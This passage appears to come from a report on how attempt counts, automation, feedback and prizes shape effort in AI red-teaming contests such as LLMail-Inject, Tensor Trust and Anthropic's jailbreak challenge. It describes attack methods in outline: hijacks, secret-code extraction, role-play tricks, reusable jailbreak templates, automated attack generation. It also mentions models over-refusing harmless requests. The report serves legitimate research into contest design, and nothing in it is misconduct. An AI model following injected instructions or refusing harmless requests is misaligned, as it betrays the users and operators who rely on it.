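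| Contest or platform | Duration | Attempts per person | Who is counted | What one attempt is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red-Teaming Challenge | 30 days | about 900 | participants | one attack on an agent |
| LLMail-Inject, main phase | 8 weeks | 597 | registrants | one email, judged automatically |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, first round | 3 weeks | 585 | participants | one attack and the agent's response |
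| Pangea's challenge | 1 month | about 400 | participants | one prompt |
| Crucible | 400 days | 128 | users with an attempt | one message, sent by hand or by a program |
| Generative Red Team 1 | 50 minutes each | about 8 | participants | one conversation |
| King Arthur | not stated | about 4 | participants, by the company's count | one paid prompt |

Much of the variation in attempts per participant comes from whether events count messages or conversations. Participants in Generative Red Team 1 sent an average of 73 messages each in 50 minutes, or 37 if the total includes the models' replies. Counting messages also undermines Stormrae's claim that King Arthur set a new benchmark for public red-teaming. King Arthur had about six times as many participants as Generative Red Team 1 but fewer prompts, even if half of the 165,000 messages in the earlier event came from the models.

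Contest length also affects these totals. The agent challenge's 900 attempts per participant average about 30 a day. The Arena's 585 average 28 a day over three weeks, or 42 if the total covers only the two main weeks. The Arena's daily rate was therefore close to the agent challenge's, and may have been higher.

Duplicates also cause differences. LLMail-Inject received 461,640 submissions over its two phases, but they contained only 208,095 different texts. Counting each text once would cut the average per registrant from 550 to 248. This may not be a better measure, because models respond partly at random, so an attack that failed once can succeed when resent unchanged. The same email may also be a sensible attack on several tasks.

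Attack success rates also depend on the unit counted. The agent challenge recorded about 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, a rate of 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an overall rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions, which can each contain several attempts.

The price of an attempt probably explains most of King Arthur's low average. Seventy percent of each credit purchase went into the prize pot. If these contributions funded all of the $28,000 paid out, participants spent about 62 cents per prompt. Attempts in the other contests were free. King Arthur participants also had little early success to keep them playing, since only one prompt in about 13,000 succeeded.

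Effort did not closely track prize money. The agent challenge and the Arena both offered about $86 per participant. LLMail-Inject had a pool of $10,000, or $16 per registrant, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024), yet its registrants averaged slightly more attempts than the Arena's participants. LLMail-Inject also lasted much longer, so this is weak evidence against the theory's first prediction, but it adds to the doubt that money is the main motive.

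A few very heavy users raise the average number of attempts far above the median. Crucible's users made 128 attempts on average, but the median user made 18. One user made 37,698, or nearly 18% of the total, and without that person the average falls to about 106. For the Arena, the concentration figures imply that the median was at most about 180, less than a third of the average, and it was probably far lower. An organiser planning a contest for 1,000 people shouldn't expect 585,000 attempts, because the total will depend mainly on how many very heavy users take part.

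### When a program makes the attempts

The number of attempts is a reasonable measure of human effort only if people make the attempts themselves. Crucible let users attack its challenges through a chat window or with their own code, and supplied sample code. It had no closing date and offered no prizes for most of this activity, so its users may differ from contest participants, but it shows how automation affects attempt counts.

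Mulla and colleagues divided the logs into sessions, ending a session whenever a user paused for more than five minutes. Using simple rules, a trained classifier and two language models, they labelled 868 of the 19,823 sessions (4.4%) as automated. They also report that 5.2% of users automated their attacks, though elsewhere the paper gives 3–5%. The 5.2% is probably a share of user-challenge pairs rather than users, since 347 of roughly 6,600 pairs involved automation.

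Automated sessions were much longer than manual ones. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts for automated sessions and 8.0 for manual ones. The automated average can't apply to all 868 automated sessions, because they would then total about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice Crucible's total of 214,271. If the manual average is right, the automated sessions averaged at most 72 attempts and produced at most 29% of the total, which would still be a large share for 4.4% of the sessions. Part of the gap comes from the classification rules, which labelled any session with more than 1,000 attempts as automated and any session with ten or fewer as manual.

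Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, against 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Automation is unlikely to account for the whole difference, because people who can write an attack program may be better at attacking models in general. But they also had more reason to write one when a challenge was hard, which would make automation look less useful than it is.

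The main advantage of automated attacks over human ones may be persistence. In one challenge, an automated session failed 613 times before it succeeded, and Mulla and colleagues think a person would have dropped that approach after a few dozen failures. People on Crucible were also fairly persistent. They spent a median of 42 minutes on challenges they never solved, compared with 22 minutes on those they solved.

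Because people (or their programs) keep trying after they fail, a high attempt count for a behaviour can reflect difficulty more than interest. Crucible's hardest challenge received 55,201 attempts, about a quarter of the total, but only 311 people tried it and 14 solved it. The challenge with the most users, 831, was much easier. To see which behaviours attract people, organisers would do better to count how many people tried each one.

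The Crucible data end in March 2025, and automating attacks has since become easier. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system that takes a goal in ordinary language and builds and runs the attacks itself. In one case study it made 7,727 attempts on a Meta model in about three hours, the same number that 13 average participants made in the entire Arena. Those attempts used only three types of attack and five ways of transforming the text. The system's developers ran this as a demonstration outside any contest, but if a contest allowed such tools, a single participant using one could dominate its statistics while adding little variety.

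Gray Swan bans automated sending, so its attempt counts reflect human effort more closely, although participants can still paste in model-written text. One of the top teams in LLMail-Inject wrote a template and had a language model generate the variants. As a measure of engagement, the number of days each person was active would be harder to inflate than the number of attempts.

### Waves and late arrivals

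Waves are supposed to bring people back, but the published data for the agent challenge and the Arena don't show whether activity jumped when a wave opened. The totals cover whole contests, and the Arena's curves are plotted by attempt instead of by date.

LLMail-Inject comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. The main phase ran from 9 December 2024 to 3 February 2025. Microsoft had planned to close it on 20 January but reserved the right to extend it if teams solved too few levels. After a break of more than five weeks, a second phase ran until 17 April with stronger defences and a filter that blocked attacks known from the first phase.

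| | Main phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Tasks | 40 | 24 |
| New registrants | 621 | 218 |
| Submissions | 370,724 | 90,916 |
| Submissions per week | about 46,300 | about 18,200 |
| Breaks | 3,018 (0.8%) | 306 (0.3%) |

Weekly submissions fell by about 60%, partly because there were fewer tasks, but submissions per task also fell by about a third. The much lower success rate, the filter that made people's best attacks useless, and the long break could each have driven participants away. The 218 new registrants show that a second phase can attract new people, but there is no count of how many of the original 621 came back.

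A wave usually brings new tasks, new prizes and new publicity at once, so even daily counts wouldn't show which of them mattered. One Gray Swan contest partly separated them. According to Gray Swan's *Dangerous Reasoning*, the contest's first week was an unpaid warm-up and the next two waves had prizes. Comparing activity across the three weeks would help show whether prizes mattered, although the unpaid week also had the advantage of novelty.

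Adding a model late causes a different problem, because attackers have already practised by then. Suppose people make 900 failed attempts on one model while working out a template, then use the template 100 times and succeed ten times. That model's attack success rate is 1%. If an equally vulnerable model joins afterwards and people attack it 100 times with the finished template, its rate is 10%. For this reason, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that adding OpenAI's o3 late may have inflated its rate. In the Arena, GPT-5.1 joined only for the second main wave, so its figures are hard to compare with those of models present from the start.

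LLMail-Inject provides some direct evidence that practice at one level helped teams at later ones, most of all where the defence was weak. Against one defence, successful teams needed an average of 157 submissions before their first break at the first level, and only about 50 at each later level. Against the toughest single detector, the average fell from 677 to 225 and then rose to more than 500. The number of submissions varied hugely between teams.

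### Deadlines and repeat contests

A contest from outside red-teaming has clearer information on timing. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 contest in which teams wrote programs to operate a simulated electricity grid without blackouts. Part-way through, the organisers offered interim prizes of $200 and $400 to teams that made their programs public. Submissions peaked at over 40 a day during this period, and new participants joined towards its end. In the organisers' experience, such peaks usually come only in the last week of a contest.

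The interim prizes do not fully explain why teams published their work. They published almost nothing in the first two weeks of the offer, and publishing picked up only after the organisers released a better example program for them to build on. Some teams then combined parts of each other's published work. A red-teaming contest that bans sharing could offer an interim prize, but not the added attraction of reusing other teams' work.

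The last-week rush in the grid contest contrasts with the HackerOne contest, where most of the activity came in the first two days. A likely reason is that teams can keep improving a grid program's score until the deadline, while participants can run out of tasks on a list of 11. Red-teaming contests with hundreds of combinations of model and behaviour should be closer to the grid contest in this respect. But a deadline may matter less in them, because a participant can write an attack in minutes, while some teams spent about two months developing their grid programs.

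Late activity can be valuable. The winning team in the grid contest was stuck at a score of about 45, as were its closest rivals, until it introduced a new training method ten days before the end. It finished at 59. If the organisers had closed the contest two weeks earlier because scores had stopped rising, they would have missed the main breakthrough. Marot and colleagues suggest running two tracks with deadlines two or three weeks apart, so that the contest gets two final rushes.

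Their contest was the third in a series. Submissions rose from 200–300 in the first, in 2019, to 700–800 in the second and more than 2,700 in the third. They credit an easier submission process, though the third contest also had two tracks. After the Arena's first round in late 2025, Gray Swan held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which gives no participation figures for them.

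A growing community doesn't show that people keep coming back. In October 2025, shortly before the Arena's first round, Gray Swan advertised more than 6,600 community members, about 14 times the number who took part. A year later the company's figure was about 15,000, but its chief executive described a shrinking pool of attackers. To find out whether repeat contests wear people out, Gray Swan would have to follow individual accounts from one round to the next, especially the 50 or so that make most of the attempts.

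## What feedback does to effort

Participants in a red-teaming challenge can judge their progress from the model's reply, the judge's verdict, their rank and, if the rules allow it, other people's attacks. Most contests combine several of these, so it is hard to tell which one people respond to. The most detailed evidence on AI attacks comes from an online game whose players could read every attack made against them. Players often copied attacks that had worked, but receiving a successful attack had no visible effect on whether they attacked anyone.

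### Four kinds of feedback

| Feedback | What a participant can learn | What may happen if it comes late |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reply | Whether the attack seemed to work, and often which part of it failed | People write several variants before they know whether the first one worked |
| The judge's verdict | Whether the attack counts as a break | People polish an attack that has already passed, or build on one that never will |
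| Rank | How well others are doing, and whether a prize is still within reach | People give up or carry on because of a gap that no longer exists |
| Other people's attacks | A method that works, often in a form they can copy | People search separately for longer, and some repeat finished work |

Mara, the invented participant from earlier, could see from the agent's reply that her attack had not stayed hidden, and the verdict determined whether that mattered. Her leaderboard rank showed how far ahead others were but didn't help her write a better attack, whereas a rival's successful email would have given her something to copy. Often the model's reply is the only feedback participants get, because they never submit most of their attempts for judging.

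Fast feedback can prevent wasted effort. *StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in breaking into computer networks, not AI models. The organisers showed teams in near-real time which alarms they had set off, partly so that nobody would unknowingly persist with a hopeless approach. But delaying feedback can keep people working. *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026) models a contest in which the organiser gets the most effort by giving no feedback at first and then revealing each success immediately. Players work throughout the silent phase, and afterwards only until they succeed. This result fits red-teaming imperfectly, because one participant can succeed many times and can largely tell from the AI model's reply whether an attack worked.

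### Tensor Trust and its record of attacks

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game of the same name, which the researchers built to study attacks on language models. The game was not a challenge in the strict sense, because it had no closing date and players competed for virtual money, but they did write attacks on real models and receive automatic verdicts.

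Each player owns a bank account guarded by a language model. The owner writes instructions telling the model to reply "access granted" only when someone enters a secret code. Other players can't see the instructions or the code, but try to get the same reply by sending their own text. Some trick the model into revealing the code and then enter it. Others get the model to grant access without the code, which is called a hijack. A successful attacker takes 5% or 10% of the owner's balance, and an owner who survives an attack earns a small reward.

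The game keeps an attack history for each account. The owner can open any entry and read the full text of the attack, the model's reply, the result and the amount of money lost. Each entry therefore provides three of the four kinds of feedback, although the reply and the verdict are about somebody else's attack.

In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined what people did with this information, using all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Of these, 415,644 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of those attacks succeeded. The remaining records were tests that players ran on their own defences or in a practice area.

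The busiest players both receive and send more attacks, so simply counting copied attacks would be misleading. Chen and colleagues therefore compared texts for the same person at the same moment. When a player received attack A, the researchers picked up to five other attacks that people had sent in the previous 24 hours to accounts with a similar balance and the same guarding model. They picked only texts that the player had not used before and did not receive in the next two weeks. They then checked whether the player sent A, or any of the others, to someone else within seven days.

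They repeated this for 245,829 received attacks, leaving out very short texts and any that contained the owner's own code. The last column below is the published count multiplied by the published rate.

| Result of the attack for the person who received it | Number of texts | Reused within a week | Approximate number of reuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It broke the defence | 13,839 | 10.0% | 1,380 |
| It revealed the code but did not open the account | 7,164 | 7.4% | 530 |
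| Near-miss | 9,621 | 1.0% | 100 |
| It failed | 215,205 | 0.72% | 1,550 |
| Matched texts the player never received | 1,220,305 | 0.03% | 400 |

Players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their defence, compared with 0.03% of the matched texts. Of the reuse within two weeks of a successful attack, 81% came on the first day.

Failed attacks were so common that they accounted for more reuses than successful ones. But this probably doesn't mean players learned from them. Once Chen and colleagues controlled for the particular text and its popularity, players were no more likely to use a text that had failed against them than one they had never received. Many of these reuses may just have been of attacks that were popular at the time.

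### Players followed the score

The near-misses help separate the effect of the model's reply from the effect of the game's verdict. In a near-miss, the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued with other words, so the game scored the attack as a failure. A research assistant who did not know the study's questions read a sample of these replies and judged that 98% granted access fully or partly. Even so, players reused near-misses about as rarely as outright failures.

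Near-misses were often the first step in a longer attack. After 58% of them, the same attacker hijacked the account within an hour. In those cases, the owner later reused the successful text 18% of the time and the near-miss 1.4% of the time. Similarly, owners reused 9.5% of the attacks that revealed their code if the attacker then stole money within an hour, but only 3.0% otherwise.

Players therefore seem to have copied attacks that had counted as successes, even when another attack had produced a convincing reply. They may not have relied on the verdict itself, because anyone who knew the rules could see that a reply with extra words would not count. Near-misses also had some influence, since players used a different version of the same attack about as often after a near-miss as after a success.

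Chen and colleagues found that receiving a successful attack was linked to which attacks players sent, but not to whether they attacked. They use this result mainly to explain who copied, but it may be their most important one for an organiser interested in effort. About 40% of players attacked someone in the week after receiving an attack, whether that attack had succeeded or failed. Those who did attack were 31 percentage points more likely to reuse the text they had received if it had succeeded.

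Reuse came mainly from players who were already active. Players who had attacked nobody in the previous week reused successful attacks only 0.4 percentage points more often than failed ones. For those who had made at least 50 attacks that week, the difference was 17.4 points. Experience made little difference after accounting for recent activity.

Newcomers rarely started by copying, but few had the chance. Only 77 of the 3,244 attackers had received an attack before making their first, and six of them used a text they had received. This is too little evidence to show whether beginners would stay longer if an organiser gave them a library of working attacks.

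Chen and colleagues also checked how many of 18,817 successful hijacks involved copied texts. In 23.2% of them, the attacker had received the same text before first using it. Such texts made up only 8.9% of the attacks examined but succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first in the game to use.

### What the matching rules out

Comparing texts for the same person rules out the simplest objection, that active players would have sent more of everything anyway. Chen and colleagues also tested several less obvious explanations.

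With the text, the defence and the sender held fixed, players were 7.3 percentage points more likely to reuse an attack if it had beaten them. The quality of the attacks doesn't explain this difference, because the same text often beat one player's defence and failed against another's. Players also don't seem to have picked up their attackers' habits by talking to them. If they had, they should also have used other attacks by the same person that they had never received, but they used these no more often than matched texts.

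However, matching cannot replace random assignment. The log shows when an attack arrived but not whether the owner opened the entry. The owner could have heard about the attack from a friend outside the game, or seen it in the same online post as the attacker. Both are realistic possibilities because the game had an active community on Discord, a chat service, and two of its popular tricks had already appeared elsewhere online. But outside contact could explain the results only if it coincided with the owner receiving that exact text and being beaten by it.

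The size of the effect also depends on which cases are included. In the strictest comparison, the reuse rate was 8.8 percentage points higher for successful attacks than for matched texts. The difference falls to 7.5 points without cases of reuse within ten minutes, which could involve one person running two accounts. It falls to 5.4 points without pairs of players who had attacked each other at least five times each. The 23.2% figure is weaker evidence than any of these because it shows only that the attacker received a text before using it.

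Copying might be even more common in a challenge that let participants see each other's attacks. Tensor Trust players could repair their defences, and 78% of those who returned within a week of a break-in had changed theirs. Attacks like the one that had beaten them then succeeded less often. In a contest where the models stay the same, a copied attack would stay useful for longer, but a rule that gave no credit for copies would remove much of the reason to make them.

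### Waves of similar attacks

If thousands of players copy the attacks that beat them, one method can dominate a game. Toyer and colleagues saw this happen in the first months of the game they studied. They sorted 3,912 successful attacks into 16 strategies, using software that groups texts by shared words, and tracked the most common strategies over nine weeks.

Most players began by asking directly for access or for the secret instructions. Later, a role-play in which the model pretended to be a talking door became popular, and players then switched to including a rare fragment of text that the model handled strangely. The sorting of attacks was imperfect, so the weekly counts are rough, but the changes were large enough to be clear.

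Players also took useful parts from successful attacks in their own histories and added them to attacks they already had. One part might make the model ignore its earlier instructions, while another made it produce the required reply. Sharing could therefore lead to new attacks as well as copies, though the new ones were often built from the same few parts.

Soon after release, the designers noticed that players at the top of the leaderboard were reusing the same attacks on weakly defended accounts. To encourage variety, they divided accounts into three ranks and restricted attacks on lower-ranked ones, for example by banning vowels, but waves of similar attacks still followed. Without a second version of the game in which players could not read attacks, nobody can tell whether the attack history reduced the total number of strategies or just made the successful ones spread faster.

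### Ratings and the decision to continue

Chen and colleagues call for experiments that randomly vary what people see after an attack, such as the full text, a summary or nothing until later. None of the AI red-teaming contests described so far includes such a comparison. The strongest evidence on how feedback affects effort comes from design and programming contests, and it may not apply to attacks on AI models.

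Gross also analysed 4,294 online contests in which small businesses bought logos. The average contest lasted nine days, offered about $295 to a single winner and attracted 37 designers. Businesses could rate each design from one to five stars while the contest was open, and on average they rated just over half of the designs.

Some designers saw the rating of their first design before submitting a second, while others submitted their second too early to see it. Among designers whose first design received one star, 51% of those who had seen the rating improved on it, compared with 26% of those who had not. The figures were 41% and 27% for two stars, 26% and 17% for three, and 11% and 6% for four. Designers who waited for a rating may have differed from those who didn't, but Gross found similar improvements when comparing consecutive designs by the same person.

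Ratings also discouraged participation. About 70% of designers whose first rating was one star submitted nothing more, while 61% of those who started with four or five stars submitted at least one more design. A business that rated every design attracted about 14 fewer designers than one that rated none. It also received between 16 and 20 fewer designs (the paper's table and text disagree), compared with an average of 116. These differences between businesses are correlational, and businesses that rate everything may differ in other ways.

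Gross simulated small contests, using costs estimated from the data, to weigh these effects against each other. Rating every design reduced the number of submissions by about 10% but multiplied the number of five-star designs by about 5.5. Nearly all of this gain came from people improving their work, since the departure of weaker designers alone raised the number of top designs by only 15%. Private ratings produced slightly more top designs than public ones because designers could improve without learning exactly how far behind they were.

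A red-teaming organiser could reasonably expect verdicts to have a similar effect, but probably a weaker one, because red-teamers can already learn a good deal from the model's reply, while logo designers have little besides feedback to guide them. Verdicts should help most when the reply is misleading.

### Rivals and originality

*Creativity Under Fire* (Gross, 2018) used software to measure how similar each design in 122 logo contests was to the designer's earlier ones. After receiving their first five-star rating, designers typically submitted a near-copy of the design that had earned it. This tendency was only about half as strong when a rival also had a five-star rating.

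The number of strong rivals mattered too. Near the end of a contest, a designer with a five-star rating had the highest estimated chance of staying in and submitting something original, 52%, when there was one five-star rival. With three or more, the chance of quitting approached 70%. The evidence again depends on timing, because designers responded to ratings they could see, while ratings that had not yet arrived had no detectable effect on their designs.

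If red-teamers respond to competition as logo designers do, one strong rival might encourage a successful red-teamer to try something new, while a crowded leaderboard might encourage them to leave. But the incentives differ because a logo contest has one winner, and a second version of a good logo does little to improve its designer's chances. Red-teamers who earn credit for reusing a template can respond to a rival by using it faster instead of trying something new.

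### Leaderboards

In prediction contests, a public leaderboard seems to increase effort on average. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 contests on Kaggle, where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from data. The contests averaged 894 teams and about $30,000 in prizes. All displayed one, so the researchers built a model of when teams stop working and used it to estimate what would happen without a leaderboard.

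According to the model, the leaderboard increased submissions by an average of 21% and the best score by 1.7%. Strong teams made most of the extra submissions. Because these figures depend on the model, Lemus and Marshall also ran 44 student contests and randomly gave half of them a leaderboard. The contests with a leaderboard again had more submissions and higher top scores.

This is evidence against the idea that showing the standings generally discourages people, though it could still do so in particular contests. The leaderboard helped more when a submission took a lot of work relative to the prize, because teams that couldn't see the standings tended to stop too early. It also helped more when strong teams' scores varied widely, as can happen when a problem has many possible solutions. Red-teaming resembles the second case but probably not the first, since an attempt can take only a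 minute or two.

The model covers what teams do after they enter, so the 21% increase is not evidence of whether a leaderboard attracts more entrants. Higher scores also don't show whether teams tried a wider range of methods. If a leaderboard had the same effect in red-teaming, effort would become more concentrated, because most of the additional attempts would come from the strongest participants.

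### Sharing solutions before the end

Only one of these comparisons directly tested the effect of letting competitors use each other's work. In *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) ran a two-week contest with 733 people on TopCoder, a website that hosts programming contests. The task was to write a program for a problem in computational biology. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups with different rules on sharing.

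In one arrangement, everyone in the group could immediately inspect and reuse each submitted solution. In another, solutions stayed secret until the contest ended. Prizes depended on rank within the group, so people who shared their work helped their direct competitors.

More people entered and they put in more effort under secrecy, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues such trials. They also worked more independently and tried a wider variety of approaches, although they spent considerable effort on weak ones. With immediate sharing, people tried fewer approaches, and their scores rose more smoothly and eventually clustered near the best result. Boudreau and Lakhani report that the sharing group produced better solutions at lower cost.

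They warn against treating that last result as a general rule. People in a shared group influence each other, so the design needed large groups and could include very few of them. The 733 participants therefore provide far fewer than 733 independent tests of the sharing rule. If someone in one group happened to find an excellent method early, everyone else in it could benefit. The researchers place more weight on the trade-off, in which sharing helps people build on what works but weakens their incentive to work and narrows the search.

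Tensor Trust gives a rough sense of how large this trade-off might be in red-teaming. If participants made 1,000 attempts, all using texts that nobody had tried before, they would produce 41 breaks at the game's 4.1% success rate for such texts. If they instead copied known attacks in half of their attempts, and those succeeded 16.4% of the time, they would produce about 102 breaks. The contest would look more successful, but only about 20 of those breaks would use a new text, so the developer would get half as many new examples.

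The real loss could be smaller, because people also improve what they copy. Tensor Trust players succeeded 8.7% of the time with texts similar but not identical to ones they had received, about twice the rate for texts they were the first to use. The loss could also be larger if copying led the whole crowd to abandon other techniques.

Whether to share participants' work during the contest depends on what the organiser wants to learn. The Innovation Growth Lab suggests that early sharing is more useful when people already know an effective solution, and secrecy when they don't. An organiser who wants to know how many models a known attack can defeat could therefore publish that attack during the contest. If nobody has managed to elicit a behaviour, keeping participants' work separate gives a better chance of finding an unfamiliar technique.

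Organisers could also reveal only some of the information. The logo designers could see their rivals' designs and the overall spread of ratings, but not which rating belonged to which design. Gross found no sign that they imitated the top-rated designs, though the website banned people for copying. A red-teaming organiser could announce that someone had broken a behaviour without publishing the attack. For security tools, Chen and colleagues propose testing a more informative version that would describe the technique but withhold the full text. They caution that a summary might still teach people enough to use the technique.

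## What prizes and scoring rules do to effort

Participants competing for money have a reason to do what the rules reward, even if the organiser wanted something else. The 2025 agent challenge paid participants for each new combination of model and behaviour they broke. Anthropic's challenge a month earlier offered nothing to those who stopped before the last of its eight levels. Other organisers have paid for careful documentation or novelty. None of these contests randomly assigned participants to different prize rules, so the better evidence on the effects of prizes comes from bug bounties, programming contests and writing tasks.

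### What six contests paid for

In the agent challenge, Gray Swan divided the $171,800 into five parts.

| Part | Total | How participants earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Total breaks | $86,000 | A high rank by number of breaks, in each of the first three waves or overall |
| Quantity | $45,000 | An equal payment for each break, from shared pools |
| First breaks | $25,800 | $300 for being first to break every behaviour in a wave on one model |
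| Over-refusals | $10,000 | $500 each for the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models refused |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 new users to score a break |

The first two parts, which made up 76% of the prize money, rewarded volume. The overall ranking paid the top 100 places, which gave people outside the top ten something to compete for. Speed broke ties.

The quantity pools also favoured speed, because only the first 15,000 breaks counted. In Gray Swan's example, 3,000 breaks would be worth $5 each. If the limit applied separately to each of the three $15,000 pools, up to 45,000 breaks could count, each worth at least $1. Participants made over 62,000 breaks, so at least 17,000 earned nothing from the pools. Someone who joined late in a wave might have found the money already gone, although Gray Swan promoted the waves partly as a chance for latecomers.

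Gray Swan paid only people who had earned at least $100 across all the prizes, and carried smaller sums over to future contests. The average participant made about 31 breaks, which would earn well under $100 at $1 each. The $100 newcomer prize was enough on its own to reach the threshold. Carrying the money over gives people below the threshold a reason to return, though some may resent the wait.

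The $300 "first break" bounty had a misleading name, because it went to the first participant to break every behaviour in a wave on the same model. Breaking eight out of nine earned none of it. This encouraged people to finish the hardest behaviour on a model instead of moving on, but the bounty was the same for the weakest model as for the strongest.

Only the over-refusal prizes explicitly required each person's entries to differ meaningfully from one another, whatever the model or behaviour. The attack prizes had no such rule, so reusing one template could be lucrative. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a template that worked on 58%, 50% and 45% of the behaviours tested on three Gemini models, and on 33% for each of two other models. If those tests covered all 44 behaviours, one participant could have used it to earn credit for about 96 breaks, worth about $480 from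 the pools alone at $5 each.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes an earlier contest in which more than 2,800 participants sent over 600,000 prompts, trying to make models produce a target phrase instead of doing their assigned task. The contest had ten increasingly difficult levels. Harder levels were worth more points, which rewarded persistence, and shorter prompts scored higher. Someone who had already beaten a level could therefore gain points by trimming words, which probably revealed little about new weaknesses. Some red-teaming exercises also limit the length of conversations. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) describes one that gave no points to submissions that exceeded a set number of turns. Such a rule saves judges' time but discourages attacks that build up over a long conversation.

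Anthropic's February 2025 challenge tested filters meant to stop a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from helping with weapons, such as chemical and biological ones. Participants had to get the model to answer a forbidden question at each of eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* lists prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight with different attacks and $20,000 for the first to do it with a single "universal jailbreak". These rules rewarded persistence and, above all, attacks that worked on many questions. Anthropic wanted to find a universal jailbreak because a real attacker could use it for any question, although such a template would add little variety to a contest that pays for each successful attack.

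The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model in eight days, an average of about 885 each. Four teams passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, one with a nearly universal one and two with several separate attacks. Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000, more than the $30,000 it had offered for first places. The other participants received no money, however close they came, though their attempts still gave Anthropic information about its filters.

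Participants in Generative Red Team 2 looked for ways in which a single model departed from its model card, a document describing how the model and its safeguards should behave. CSET reports that they also had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. An attack that works 3% of the time has a 78% chance of working at least once in 50 tries, so in a contest that counts only successful attacks, someone who keeps resending it will probably get full credit. The rule at Generative Red Team 2 encouraged careful reporting over volume, but judging the reports by hand took the whole weekend.

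OpenAI's 2025 Kaggle contest offered $500,000 for previously unreported vulnerabilities in two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Areas of interest included deception, tool misuse and changes in behaviour when a model recognises a test. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, objected that it was unclear which vulnerabilities counted as already known. Without a list of known vulnerabilities, participants may spend weeks on a flaw that OpenAI has already recorded, and cautious ones may not start. A prize for novelty also gives people little reason to check whether old problems remain, and Weedon pointed out that the contest placed little emphasis on familiar harms such as misinformation.

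IPI Black, Gray Swan's $300,000 contest of October 2026, released new attack scenarios every week until 2 November. This schedule may favour speed over long work on one difficult scenario. Kahn gives the total prize money but not how Gray Swan divided it, so it is unclear which kind of effort earned the most. Gray Swan had published no results by early December 2026. The company also added beginner challenges, training certificates and a route into paid private testing for top performers. Career rewards in the 2025 challenge depended on volume too, since the ten people with the most breaks were eligible for fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute.

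### The effect of prize size

Anthropic paid about $162 per participant, and participants averaged about 110 chats a day. The agent challenge offered about $86 per participant, and participants averaged about 30 attempts a day. The contests differed in too many other ways to attribute the difference in effort to the money. Anthropic's contest lasted eight days and the agent challenge lasted a month, and people can sustain a faster pace over the shorter period. Anthropic's participants also all faced the same defence and had to beat every level, while participants in the agent challenge could look for easier targets.

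The prize figures are also misleading. Anthropic's participants knew about the $10,000 and $20,000 prizes, not the $55,000 it eventually paid. The prize per participant depends on how many people take part, so it is partly a result of the contest. In the agent challenge, the prize pool grew after the announcement and had reached $170,000 by 2 April, four days before the end, according to Gray Swan (2025). Some participants may have made attempts before they knew the full amount. Sponsors may also put more money into contests they already expect to be popular, which would produce a correlation between prizes and effort even if prizes had no effect on effort.

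An organiser could learn more by varying the prizes within a contest, for example by doubling the payment for a randomly chosen half of the behaviours. The extra attempts on those behaviours would show how strongly participants respond to money. But some of those attempts would come from people who had switched from the lower-paying behaviours, so the comparison would overstate the effect on total effort.

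In July 2024, Google raised its posted bug bounty rewards for the most serious bugs by up to 200%, after more than a decade without a substantial change. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines 957 bugs that 487 people reported to Google between January 2023 and December 2024. After the increase, the monthly number of bugs rose by about 13, or 37%. The study could not establish that the higher rewards caused this overall rise, but it found a clearer increase in high-value bugs.

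After Google raised its rewards, experienced bug hunters shifted their attention towards the better-paid targets. The raise did not increase the number of newcomers, but it attracted a few very productive ones. If red-teamers respond in the same way, a larger prize for hard behaviours would mainly change what skilled people work on, and an organiser who wants a bigger crowd would need another approach. The comparison is limited because bugs can take months to find and the main analysis covers only the six months after the raise. Some of the extra work at Google may also have been drawn from other companies' programmes, since no large rival raised its rewards in that period.

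Effort depends on the number of competitors as well as the prize. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, analysed 9,661 software contests. Adding competitors reduced the effort of those already taking part, as contest theory predicts, but made it more likely that somebody would find an exceptional solution. The less clear it was how to solve a problem, the more this higher chance of an exceptional solution mattered relative to the loss of effort. A behaviour that many people already know how to elicit may therefore need only a few participants, while one that nobody has yet elicited probably benefits from many.

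Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) found in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* that a bug hunter's chance of finding another bug in the same programme falls too quickly for higher rewards to make up for it. Bug hunters therefore have a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where easy bugs remain. If a red-teamer's first break takes an hour and the tenth takes 20 hours, the payment for the tenth would have to be 20 times as large to keep the hourly return the same. A wave of new behaviours offers some of the attraction of a new programme within the same contest, but it may also draw red-teamers away from old behaviours just as those become difficult enough to be interesting.

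### Money and enjoyment

Many participants seem to enjoy red-teaming, and payment can make an enjoyable task less appealing. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) reviewed 128 experiments on rewards and motivation. People who expected a tangible reward for an interesting task tended to spend less of their free time on it afterwards, while people who were praised tended to spend more.

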